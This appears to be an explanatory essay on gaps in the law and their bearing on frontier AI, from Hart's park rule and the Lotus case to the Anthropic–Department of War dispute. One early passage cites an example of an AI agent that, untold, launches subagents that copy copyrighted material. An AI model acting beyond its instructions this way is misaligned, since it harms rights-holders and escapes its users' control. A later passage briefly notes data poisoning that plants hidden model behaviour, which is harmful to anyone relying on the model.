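# What to do when existing law gives no answer on AI

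## What it means for the law to give no answer

A gap in the law, or lacuna, is a question that the existing rules of a legal system do not decide. Gaps arise because legislators, treaty negotiators and judges work with certain situations in mind, and people eventually do things that none of them foresaw. Lawyers disagree about what should follow. Some hold that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. Others hold that a court must find an answer anyway, often by analogy, which means applying a rule made for one kind of case to a different case that resembles it in the respect that justifies the rule. Others accept that a court may declare that the law has no answer, a finding called *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), and some think that a gap calls for restraint where the possible harm is serious. This old dispute now extends to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose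 AI systems at a given time, because the companies that build these systems and the governments that buy them do things that no legislature has considered.

People use the word "gap" for at least four different situations, and a remedy that suits one of them can be useless for another.

### One park, four gaps

The standard example comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), he imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. A town with that rule might have to decide whether it covers a delivery drone.

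Suppose first that the drone never enters the park. It hovers over the street outside and photographs everyone on the benches, and its owner sells the pictures. The town has a rule about vehicles but none about photographs, so the law is silent here.

Now suppose the drone flies in and drops a parcel by the pond. A van is clearly a vehicle and a kite is not. The drone carries goods under its own power, as a van does, but never touches the paths. The problem here is vagueness, because a rule exists but nobody can tell from its words whether it applies to the drone.

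A conflict involves two rules that cannot both be obeyed. Suppose the council amends its bylaw banning vehicles from the park so that "vehicle" includes drones, but also licenses the park café on condition that all its supplies arrive by drone on the lawn behind the kitchen. The café owner cannot comply with both the bylaw and the licence. Most legal systems have tie-breakers (a higher law beats a lower one, a later law beats an earlier one, a specific law beats a general one), which resolve many apparent conflicts. A gap remains only where the tie-breakers don't settle which rule applies.

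In the last variation, the bylaw names drones, no other rule contradicts it, and a drone comes down on a family's picnic. Either nobody can find out who sent it, or the sender is known but lives abroad, and no court that would hear the family has power over him. The conduct was unlawful, but the rule cannot be enforced, and the better definition of "vehicle" that would resolve the vagueness in the pond example would not help the family.

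Writers on AI agents (AI systems that act with little human direction, for example by using websites or running code) tend to have this missing party or court in mind when they describe a gap in the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls it the "legal attribution gap". For each act of an agent, a court would need to know which legal person it acted for, whether that person had the authority and capacity to do the act, and what rights and obligations follow. The answers are harder to trace when one agent hands part of the task to another. In an example from *Operational Agency* (2026), a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system, without being told to, launches subordinate agents that copy large quantities of copyrighted material. The agent itself cannot be the missing party, since *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found that AI systems count as objects,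 not holders of rights and duties, everywhere the law has addressed the question. Still, the gap may be narrower than its name suggests. There is usually a user, a company that deployed the agent and a developer, and the difficulty is deciding which of them should be held responsible. That often depends on vague rules in agency law and negligence, which courts have a good deal of practice applying.

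### Why rules have blurred edges

Hart's main interest was vagueness. In the 1958 article he said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*, he called the same feature "open texture" and explained why no drafter can get rid of it.

He argues, roughly, that lawmakers have to use general words because they cannot direct each person individually. Such words work because everyone agrees on the familiar cases, but new cases turn up that share only some of the familiar ones' features. Rules of interpretation help only so far, because they also consist of general words. Whoever decides must ask whether the new case is sufficiently like the plain one in the respects that matter. He concludes that the answer is a choice, even when there are good reasons for it.

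More careful drafting would not solve this problem, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances and because their aims are subject to what Hart called "indeterminacy of aim". When the town banned vehicles, it decided that quiet in the park was worth more than the convenience of motorists. It did not decide whether quiet is worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody had raised the question. Someone has to decide that for the first time when the toy car arrives, and the same is true of the drone. An invention therefore leaves a rule unclear both because lawmakers did not know about it and because they never made the choice it requires.

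A judge can hide the choice by fixing the meaning of the word in advance. The judge might decide that a vehicle is whatever travels on land, carries a person and moves under its own power, and then apply this test everywhere. Hart pointed out that such a judge would have to ban the electric toy car from the park and admit the airplane. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), where it held that a statute against taking a stolen vehicle across state lines did not cover an aircraft. Hart accepted that courts sometimes read statutes this way deliberately. A court may believe that criminal statutes should carry the meaning that would occur to an ordinary person, which is itself a policy.

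Legislators can also write laws for situations they cannot foresee. They may set a broad standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and let an agency specify the details for each industry. Or they may require reasonable care and let courts decide afterwards what that meant. Such standards leave very little conduct wholly unregulated, since almost any act can be careless. But people may learn what the law required only after they have broken it.

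Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the 1958 debate, argued that even core cases could be uncertain. His example was a working military truck that local patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial. It is a vehicle by any ordinary test, but whether the rule forbids it seems to depend on what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, took Fuller to be claiming that the words of a rule could never settle an outcome by themselves. That probably goes too far, because most drivers who see the sign know what to do. The disagreement matters less for the drone, because Hart and Fuller would both have had the judge look at the purpose of the ban.

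### Whether silence is a gap at all

Hart's student Joseph Raz argued that vagueness and conflict leave real gaps in the law, but that silence, the case most people think of first, ordinarily does not. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, set out Raz's argument in symbols and then argued against it.

Raz worked with conclusive reasons, meaning reasons strong enough to settle what a person must do. Write R*p* for "there is a conclusive reason to do *p*", and put L in front for "according to law". The law gives a complete answer about *p* if either LR*p* is true (the law requires *p*) or L¬R*p* is true (according to law, nothing requires *p*). A gap caused by silence would be a case in which neither is true:

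¬(LR*p* ∨ L¬R*p*)

Raz then added a premise. If it is false that the law requires *p*, then according to law nothing requires *p*, and the other way round:

¬LR*p* ↔ L¬R*p*

With this premise, we can replace L¬R*p* with ¬LR*p* in the definition of a gap. A gap is then a case where ¬(LR*p* ∨ ¬LR*p*), meaning that the law neither requires *p* nor fails to require it. This is a contradiction, so no such case can exist.

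Suppose the owner of the drone outside the park wants to photograph the people on the benches. No law prohibits this, so he may do it. If a visitor sues him, the judge should dismiss the claim because no law gives her the right she is claiming. Raz regarded the principle that whatever is not prohibited is permitted as a closure rule, a default that prevents gaps in a legal system by giving every unregulated act a legal status. He thought the principle was true by the meaning of its words, so that no legislature had to enact it.

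The parcel by the pond is different because, on Raz's account, it is neither true nor false that the law requires the drone to stay out, so the premise has nothing definite to apply to. The same holds for the café owner with two incompatible duties. In such cases judges have discretion. Raz also recognised gaps where the law appeals to morality, for instance by refusing to enforce immoral contracts. *Raz on Gaps* raises the difficulty that English law has several such rules, yet English lawyers still know that many contracts are binding.

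Navarro made two objections to treating the law's silence as permission. First, if "permitted" means only "not prohibited", the closure rule amounts to the statement that an act is not prohibited if and only if it is not prohibited, which is true but cannot decide a lawsuit. Second, a judge may well have a duty to dismiss claims that no law supports, but that duty must come from a source such as a statute, a constitution or a settled practice of the courts, not from the meaning of "permitted".

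The second objection looks right, and it matters in practice. If one town enacts "visitors may take photographs" and another enacts nothing, a photographer breaks no rule in either, but only the first town's authorities have considered photography and decided to protect it. Philosophers call an enacted permission strong and the absence of a prohibition a weak permission. People arguing about AI often treat a weak permission as if it were a strong one.

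If Navarro is right, the effect of the law's silence varies between legal systems, and even between courts. Criminal courts in most countries apply the principle that there is no punishment without a law (*nulla poena sine lege*), so they acquit a defendant when no law prohibits the conduct. The rules for civil claims vary more. Between states, the nearest equivalent is the Lotus presumption, drawn from a 1927 judgment, that a state may do whatever international law does not forbid. Its standing is disputed.

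### The law as it is and the law as it should be

The visitor who loses her case against the photographer will probably still complain of a gap in the law, meaning that there ought to be a rule. Lawyers distinguish the law as it stands (*lex lata*) from the law that someone would like to see (*lex ferenda*). The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, whom Hart quoted, wrote that "the existence of law is one thing; its merit or demerit is another."

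Jeremy Bentham, Austin's predecessor, worried about people confusing law with morality in either direction, and both mistakes appear in arguments about legal silence. Some people reason that a practice is so harmful that the law must already prohibit it, and others that a practice must be acceptable because no law prohibits it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on designing AI systems to comply with law, gives a reason to resist the second inference: legal rules encode only a small part of what a community values, so a system that obeyed all of them could still behave badly.

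Vagueness makes it harder to separate what the law is from what it ought to be. A judge deciding about the parcel drone will consult some idea of what the rule ought to achieve, and Hart's critics concluded that "is" and "ought" merge in such cases. Hart replied that people who condemn a decision as bad law rely on the distinction, since they accept that it is law and say that it should not be. The distinction is useful for AI, where someone who writes "the law forbids" may be reporting what the law is or proposing what it should be.

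### Where international law comes from

Judging whether international law is silent requires knowing where to look for it. The usual list of sources is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court. The court applies treaties, which bind the states that have accepted them; customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law; and general principles of law, which are common to national legal systems or formed within the international one. Judicial decisions and the writings of leading scholars help the court determine what the rules are. The judges may decide on grounds of fairness alone only if both sides agree. The list was written in 1920 for the court's predecessor, according to a speech published by the International Court of Justice (2019).

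Each of these sources has a different weakness when a technology is new. States negotiate treaties slowly and can refuse to join them. Custom depends on practice, and there may be hardly any for a technology that has existed for three years. General principles are the most likely to cover a new case, but they are so broad that both states in a dispute can usually appeal to them.

Within a country, parliament can fill a gap in the law by passing a statute that binds everyone, and a person who is sued cannot end the case by refusing to appear. International law has no general legislature, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so neither a citizen nor an AI company can bring one. Hart thought these absences made international law resemble a simple society, with rules of conduct but no settled procedures for changing them or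 judging breaches. He did not conclude that it was not law, and *International Law*, from the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog EJIL: Talk!, notes that he spent most of his chapter on the subject answering sceptics who did. Still, the picnic problem, a clear rule with no court to apply it, is common between countries, and gaps in international law can last for decades.

### Why frontier AI raises these questions

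New technologies have long unsettled the law, and lawmakers tend to respond with a rule for the use that alarmed them. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, by Liu, Maas and colleagues, traces this pattern with deepfakes, realistic fake images and videos that became easy to make around 2017. Virginia banned their use for non-consensual pornography in 2019, and California and China passed their own bans that autumn. Critics found loopholes at once, and the focus on video drew attention away from forged text. Each narrow rule fills one gap but leaves similar cases uncovered. Definitions are also unsettled. According to *Mind The Gap* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator concedes that there is "no legal definition of agentic AI", the EU's data protection supervisor uses a definition that requires several agents working together, and New Zealand's framework requires only one.

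Frontier AI produces more of these cases than most inventions because it is general-purpose, can act, and makes laborious work easy. Many rules depended on that labour without mentioning it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, observed in a 2026 statement that American law lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. That mattered less when nobody could read them all, and the statutes largely don't address whether officials may now have AI analyse them for a whole population. When an AI agent does something on another person's website without being told to, the problems of vagueness and the missing party arise together, because the rules on unauthorised access assume a human intruder with a state of mind. When a company trains a system that its own leaders describe as dangerous, perhaps catastrophically so, plenty of law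 deals with harm after it happens, and some deals with testing and disclosure, but very little addresses whether the company may build the system at all.

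## The view that whatever international law does not forbid is allowed

The idea that states may do whatever international law does not forbid comes from a case about a shipping accident, and lawyers call it the Lotus presumption after one of the ships. The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided the case by the narrowest possible margin, and lawyers still disagree about what the ruling established.

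### The collision of 2 August 1926

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus collided with the Turkish coal ship Boz-Kourt on the high seas, a few miles north of Cape Sigri in the Aegean. The Boz-Kourt broke in two and sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The French crew did what they could for the people in the water, ten of whom survived, and then continued to Constantinople.

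Lieutenant Demons, the first officer of the Lotus, had been the officer of the watch. On 5 August the Turkish authorities asked him to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. They also arrested Hassan Bey, the captain of the Boz-Kourt, who was among the survivors. After the victims' families complained, the public prosecutor charged both men with manslaughter. Demons objected that Turkish courts had no jurisdiction over him. The Criminal Court overruled him and on 15 September sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. Hassan Bey received a slightly heavier sentence.

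France protested, and the two governments agreed to send the dispute to The Hague. The governing treaty, the Convention of Lausanne of 1923, left questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties to "the principles of international law" without listing any. Its negotiators had considered a Turkish proposal to extend Turkey's jurisdiction to some crimes committed abroad and a draft that confined it to crimes committed in Turkey, but they dropped both. France argued that the rejection of the Turkish proposal showed that Turkey had no such power. The judges replied that the rejection of the narrower draft would equally support the opposite conclusion.

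### Who had to produce a rule

France mainly argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that gave it jurisdiction. Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless doing so conflicted with a rule. Neither side could rely on a treaty about collisions, so the case depended heavily on which of them had to find a rule.

The court agreed with Turkey, partly on the narrow ground that the two governments had asked which principles Turkey had violated, if any, which is a question about prohibitions. The judges also argued more broadly that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will, expressed in treaties or in usages that they accept as law. They concluded, "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

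The court paired this sentence with a limit that people quote much less often. Unless a rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form" in the territory of another state. If a Turkish warship had stopped the Lotus on the high seas and sent an officer aboard to investigate, Turkey would have broken international law, because a ship there is subject only to the authority of the state whose flag it flies. Demons did not have this protection because the police arrested him in Constantinople. The court held that a state has wide discretion within its own territory to apply its law even to events abroad, limited only by prohibitive rules.

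The judges then looked for a prohibition. France pointed out that criminal trials after collisions were rare and claimed that only the accused officer's flag state ever held them, which it said suggested that other states accepted a duty not to prosecute. The judges answered that this would show only that states had often chosen not to prosecute, and that abstention becomes custom only when states abstain because they believe they must. Italian and Belgian courts had also exercised criminal jurisdiction over foreign ships' officers after collisions, and neither France nor Germany seemed to have protested. Since the victims died on a Turkish ship, Turkey could treat the offence as one committed on its own territory, though France could have tried Demons as well.

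The twelve judges split equally, and the president, Max Huber, decided the case with his casting vote. The split exaggerates the disagreement on the general question, because John Bassett Moore, the American judge, dissented only over an article of the Turkish penal code that he connected with the prosecution. That article allowed Turkey to punish foreigners for offences abroad against Turkish victims.

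### What the treaties reversed

The international lawyer Andrew Serdy (2026) separates the broad principle that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit from a narrow rule that, after a collision, each ship's flag state may prosecute an offence if some element of it occurred aboard its own ship. States reversed the collision rule in a 1952 Brussels convention, and confirmed the reversal in the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under all three, only the flag state of the accused's ship or the state of his nationality may prosecute him, so only France could try Demons if the same accident happened today.

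These treaties do not count against the broad principle. If anything, they fit it, because the governments that disliked the result agreed on a prohibition, although the first one took them twenty-five years. The reversal is also narrower than it might seem. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal considered the Enrica Lexie incident, in which Italian marines on an Italian merchant ship shot two Indian fishermen they had mistaken for pirates. It held that the 1982 provision did not apply, because a shooting is not an incident "of navigation", and that India shared jurisdiction with Italy. Serdy takes this as an implied endorsement of the 1927 reasoning on jurisdiction.

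### Why freedom might be the right default

The presumption originally rested on the theory that a state's duties come only from its own consent, so a state is free where it has consented to no limit. Austin had denied that any law properly so called could bind sovereign states, since a sovereign has no superior. The German jurist Georg Jellinek answered that states can bind themselves. *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* (Vöhringer 2021) traces the 1927 judgment to Jellinek's school, whose members included Huber and Dionisio Anzilotti, the judge who drafted it.

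Few international lawyers would now accept the theory in that form. Custom can bind a state that never agreed to it. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on torture, bind every state, and no treaty can set them aside. The UN Security Council can impose duties on all members of the United Nations. Vöhringer concedes all this but argues that the presumption holds without the theory, because it concerns only what a judge should conclude after finding no prohibition, not where prohibitions come from. A state that tortures prisoners and has never signed a treaty against torture is at first presumed to be acting lawfully, but the presumption ends once the judge finds the peremptory norm.

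The practical argument is stronger than the theoretical one. The judges in 1927 observed that if a state had to cite a permissive rule whenever it exercised jurisdiction, many courts would be paralysed because they could find no rule that everyone accepted. Vöhringer gives the example of an unexpected pandemic. If states needed authorisation for everything they did, a government could not take emergency measures until a rule permitting them had formed, and no world authority could act in its place. This is persuasive for governments responding to a danger. But the presumption also protects a government whose own new activity is the danger, and then waiting for a rule may do much less harm than going ahead.

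Defenders can also appeal to the equality of states. A small country doesn't need permission from large ones, and it can legally act unless someone can point to a rule against it. But the same freedom is more useful to states with the means to use it. In 1960, no rule stopped any country from putting a satellite into orbit, but only the United States and the Soviet Union were able to do it.

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wrote the *Pure Theory of Law*, gave the idea its most general form. He held that a legal system regulates conduct both by commanding or forbidding some acts and by permitting the rest. A court can therefore always decide, which makes this a closure rule in the full sense. If a claimant demands something that no rule obliges the defendant to do, the court applies existing law by dismissing the claim. Kelsen thought that people who claim there is a gap in the law usually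 mean that they find this outcome unjust. He said the same of international law, where a state is legally free if no treaty or custom obliges it, and an international court can say so.

Navarro's objection to Raz applies here too. A judge's duty to dismiss a claim has to come from some source, and the list in Article 38 includes no rule that silence favours the defendant. The best evidence for such a rule is how international judges behave. Vöhringer collects examples:

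- In 1951 the International Court of Justice considered the lines from which Norway measured its coastal waters. The judges looked for a rule that prohibited them, not for one that authorised them, and found none.
- In the same year, the court considered Colombia's protection of a Peruvian refugee, Haya de la Torre, to whom it had wrongly granted asylum. The relevant convention did not settle whether Colombia had to hand him over, and the judges refused to read its silence as a duty to do so.
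- In 1986 the court held, in a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States, that no rule limits the level of a state's armaments except rules that the state has accepted.

Even in the 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which many lawyers read as a *non liquet* (a finding that the law gives no answer), the judges began by looking for prohibitions. Vöhringer notes that the court seems reluctant to name the Lotus principle when it reasons this way. His examples still make a fairly good case that judges apply the presumption in practice, at least in the kinds of dispute that reach the court.

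### What a weak permission is worth

If states may do whatever international law does not forbid, a state acts lawfully when no rule prohibits its conduct. But the state has only a weak permission, meaning that its conduct is not prohibited, rather than a right to act.

The right of self-defence recognised in the UN Charter is a strong permission and an exception to the Charter's general ban on force. The 1986 ruling about armaments gives only a weak permission. Nicaragua could lawfully enlarge its army, but another state could lawfully refuse to sell it weapons, and a new treaty limit would have ended that freedom for any state that accepted it.

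A weak permission also does not excuse the consequences of an act. One of the "absurd" propositions that Serdy says people attribute to the 1927 judgment is that a state may do something no rule specifically prohibits, even if doing it breaks another prohibition. Suppose that no rule of international law mentions data centres and a government builds one beside a river that it shares with a neighbour. If the plant's waste poisons the river, the government cannot defend itself on the ground that no rule mentions data centres.

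The most prominent recent example concerns Kosovo, whose leaders declared independence from Serbia in February 2008. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a non-binding advisory opinion on whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". Many states discussed the Lotus principle in their arguments. In 2010 the court took the question to be whether international law prohibited the declaration, found no prohibition that applied, and concluded that the declaration "did not violate" international law. The court contrasted this question with the one Canada's government had put to the Canadian Supreme Court, which was whether there was a *right* to carry out Quebec's secession.

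In *Declaration of Judge Simma*, Bruno Simma agreed with the court's result but called its reasoning an "old, tired view of international law". He complained that the court had gone straight from the lack of a prohibition to permissibility, although an act that no rule prohibits may be tolerated, permissible or even desirable. He observed that the court would have given the same answer even if international law had clearly entitled Kosovo to declare independence. He also thought that the judges should have considered whether international law can be deliberately silent, neither approving nor condemning an act. He distinguished such silence, which judges can describe as the law's position, from *non liquet*, where they cannot answer because the law is unclear.

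*Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?* (2011) similarly concludes that the Court reached the right result by a method that was not fully satisfactory. Simma's criticism is best understood as a warning about how people use such opinions. "Did not violate" accurately describes a weak permission, but politicians can easily present it as a right. His idea of deliberate silence is harder to apply, because somebody has to show that the silence was intended. The Lausanne negotiators knew they disagreed about Turkey's jurisdiction, and their silence still didn't settle which state had to point to a rule.

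### The case against the presumption

Bernard Loder, the court's former president, summed up Turkey's position in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* as the claim that "every door is open unless it is closed" by treaty or custom. He thought this contrary to the spirit of international law, which was mostly unwritten and depended on a general consensus among states.

Loder's more damaging argument starts, like the majority's, from the independence of states. He reasoned that the criminal law of one independent state cannot reach what a foreigner does in the territory of another. Because this follows from independence itself, nobody has to prove a custom to that effect, and a state that claims an exception must show that other states have accepted it. Loder began with France's independence rather than Turkey's, so he put the burden of proof on Turkey, where the majority had put it on France.

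The presumption that states may do whatever international law does not forbid works well for acts that stay within one country, such as Norway's choice of baselines or Nicaragua's decisions about its army, at least until they affect someone else. It is weak when one state's act limits another's freedom, because both can ask a court not to presume restrictions on their independence, and the presumption gives no reason to prefer either. A judge then needs some other principle, such as which state has the closer connection with the event.

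Some scholars defend the judgment but deny that it supports the broad principle. Much in the judgment supports this reading. The judges were writing about jurisdiction, not state conduct in general. They said international law exists to regulate coexistence between states and achieve common aims, which are odd foundations for a general freedom to act. They called the lack of agreed limits on jurisdiction "lacunae" that conventions would fill. They also said the result would be the same if one started from France's theory that criminal law is territorial. But their reason was that France would first have to prove that theory as a custom, which indirectly relies on the same presumption that states are free to act unless a rule forbids it. The judges may not have needed a general freedom to decide the case, but they argued as if states had one.

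The *Joint separate opinion of Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal* (2002), written in the Arrest Warrant case, called the 1927 passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations". Serdy attributes this widely quoted remark to the International Court of Justice itself, but it does not appear in the court's judgment. The case concerned a warrant that a Belgian magistrate had issued for Abdulaye Yerodia, the Congolese foreign minister, and the majority decided it on his immunity, without ruling on Belgium's jurisdiction. The three judges thought that other tendencies had overtaken the era of laissez-faire, among them treaties against war crimes, hijacking and torture, and that the passage would be dangerous in some fields. Yet they used its method a few paragraphs later. They looked for a rule against issuing such a warrant for someone abroad, found only the ban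 on exercising criminal jurisdiction inside another state without permission, and concluded that the warrant seemed in principle to violate no prohibition.

The law of jurisdiction has moved towards the view of the 1927 dissenters. Most lawyers now agree that a state may apply its law to events abroad only if it has a recognised connection with them, for example because the person who acted is its national. That looks like the permissive rule that France demanded. Vöhringer replies that requiring authorisation is the same as banning unauthorised acts, so states have simply adopted a prohibition with exceptions, and the presumption still applies to whatever no prohibition covers. The logic is sound, but it gives the presumption a much smaller role than its reputation suggests. The presumption could formally survive even if broad prohibitions covered nearly everything states wanted to do. It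 cannot settle whether a general prohibition already exists, which is what matters in a real dispute.

### Britain, cyber operations and frontier AI

Governments now disagree over whether sovereignty itself forbids some cyber operations. In May 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, gave the first ministerial statement of the British view in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*. He accepted sovereignty as a general principle but denied that it creates a specific rule against cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervention, which covers coercing another state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. On this view, a British agency that secretly copied files from a foreign government's network would not break international law on sovereignty grounds alone. Just Security reported that Wright also warned in the speech against letting cyberspace become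 a "grey area".

In 2022 a later Attorney General, Suella Braverman, set out the British position in more detail in *International Law in Future Frontiers*. According to Lawfare, she tried to move past the dispute over sovereignty by proposing a broader reading of the ban on intervention, while most states continued to reject the British view.

Like the Lotus presumption, the British argument puts the burden on whoever claims that a rule exists. Britain's opponents can cite the same judgment. If a state may not exercise its power "in any form" in another's territory, then an intelligence officer in Cheltenham who remotely takes control of a server in Paris may be doing just that. The judges in 1927 were thinking of boarding parties and did not consider remote intrusion. Kolb (2025), in *Les coordonnées juridiques du principe du Lotus*, says the underlying difficulty is deciding when international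 law contains no prohibition. Britain wants a rule that specifically covers the conduct, while its critics think the general rule of sovereignty is enough.

Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, groups the other governments by what they count as a breach of sovereignty. France and the African Union, which represents fifty-five states, hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful. Most Western governments accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United States has said that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", without committing itself to a separate rule of sovereignty. Kurosaki attributes these differences largely to national interest. A rule against any intrusion would restrict GCHQ, Britain's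 signals intelligence agency, and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency, while states that are mostly targets would gain protection and give up little.

The presumption allows a state to build frontier AI, but this permission is limited. No general treaty or settled custom forbids a government to train a very capable model, and the 1986 ruling on armaments suggests that judges would not infer a limit just because the subject is serious. But other governments may lawfully refuse to supply chips or expertise, and the state must still follow every rule that its system might lead it to break, including the duty to prevent serious harm to other states.

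The same default also helps those who would steal from the builder. The most valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If a foreign agency copies them, the original still works, so there is no damage or loss of functionality. The theft also falls outside the ban on intervention, because it does not force the victim's government to change a policy. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour, is no easier to fit under these rules. The behaviour may go unnoticed for months or years, and Kurosaki reports research showing that for as little as $60 an attacker could have poisoned part of the datasets behind major models. Under the French and African view, both operations are unlawful at the moment of access, but neither is clearly unlawful under the British view.

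A state that has suffered a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop. Without a breach, it can only take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats, or plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril. Kurosaki gives the example of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, which in 2023 tested AI-equipped drones whose models the partners retrained in flight. If an adversary had stolen or poisoned the training data, Britain would have had no clear legal basis for calling the intrusion a violation of its sovereignty.

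Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the stricter rule, partly because governments now describe model weights as national security assets. The evidence is mixed. Under the test the judges applied in 1927, a custom against network intrusion exists only if states hold back because they feel obliged to, and the states with the most capable hackers do not hold back. Kurosaki answers with the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, under which a state that breaks a rule and denies having done so, as China and Russia usually do, leaves the rule intact. That answer works for governments that profess the rule, but not for Britain, which has said publicly that it does not believe the rule exists. A government whose weights are stolen can still impose sanctions or bring criminal charges, as the United States did against Chinese military officers in 2014, because neither requires showing that the theft broke international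 law.

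## Who may rely on the law's silence: the dispute over "all lawful uses" of AI

In international law, the Lotus presumption leaves every state equally free to do what no rule forbids. Inside a country, most legal systems give that freedom to private people but require the government to have a legal basis for its actions. The difference became important for AI in 2026, when the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models and the company refused.

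### Opposite defaults for citizens and governments

In a 1990s case about a county council that had banned deer hunting on its land, the English judge John Laws stated the rule that a private person may do anything the law does not prohibit, while a public body must be able to justify whatever it does by positive law, meaning law that somebody has made. A private landowner could have banned the hunt out of dislike. The council lost because it held the land under a statute that let it act only for the benefit of the area, and the councillors had voted largely on moral grounds.

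In 1952 the US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to President Harry Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do this, so the mill owners did not have to find a law prohibiting it.

The usual justification for this default is that a government exists to serve purposes other people have set for it and can arrest, tax and fine those who disagree. The default also comes from constitutions and case law, so Navarro's objection that a judge cannot decide a case from silence alone does not apply to it.

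The requirement of a legal basis matters most for official acts that would be wrongs if anyone else did them, such as entering a house or taking property, and much less for acts that any private person may do. In 1979 an English antiques dealer, James Malone, lost a case against the police for tapping his telephone. No statute authorised the taps, but Judge Robert Megarry reasoned that Post Office staff had made the recordings on the Post Office's own equipment, without trespassing, and that no law forbade this. He added that the subject badly needed legislation. Malone then went to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 1984 that a state may interfere with private life only if its law makes reasonably clear when it may do so. Parliament passed a statute the following year.

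European governments therefore need a legal basis for surveillance even when it breaks no ordinary rule. American law has no equally general requirement. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so its protection depends largely on whether judges consider what an official did to be a search.

### Buying location and browsing data

Since the 1970s the Supreme Court has held that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling five to four that investigators should have gotten a warrant before obtaining 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, because such records reveal so much about a person's life.

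In *Carpenter*, investigators had compelled phone companies to hand over the records. Data brokers sell their records willingly, to advertisers as well as agencies, and often get them from ordinary phone apps. Government lawyers have argued that buying something on the open market is not a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senate staff that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercially available data. The National Security Agency later confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, but not the content of their messages.

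Statutes leave the same opening. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from giving customers' records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover data brokers. A phone company therefore cannot sell a customer's location data to the FBI, but an app developer can sell it to a broker, who can sell it to the FBI. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this "data broker loophole" in 2024, but the Senate did not. *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* (Huddleston, 2026) still listed the loophole among the things Congress should fix. Police need a warrant to tap a phone or monitor emails, and Huddleston suggested a similar procedure for purchased data. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* adds that the United States has no general federal privacy law that might limit such purchases indirectly.

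Treating officials like other customers has some merit. It would be odd if an insurance company could buy a dataset that a detective looking for a kidnapped child could not. But the insurance company can't arrest anyone, and the detective's purchase covers everybody in the dataset, most of whom have nothing to do with the case.

An agency that buys data has some legal basis for doing so. Congress has given it a mission and a budget, and a 1981 executive order requires intelligence agencies to follow approved procedures when they collect information about Americans. But these authorities are so general that they would cover almost any purchase. Congress has not had to vote on whether the government should be able to reconstruct most people's movements, and much of the reason for requiring a legal basis is to force such a vote.

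### From a contract term to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The Department raised no security objection to these limits at the time, and it granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

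In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

When Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

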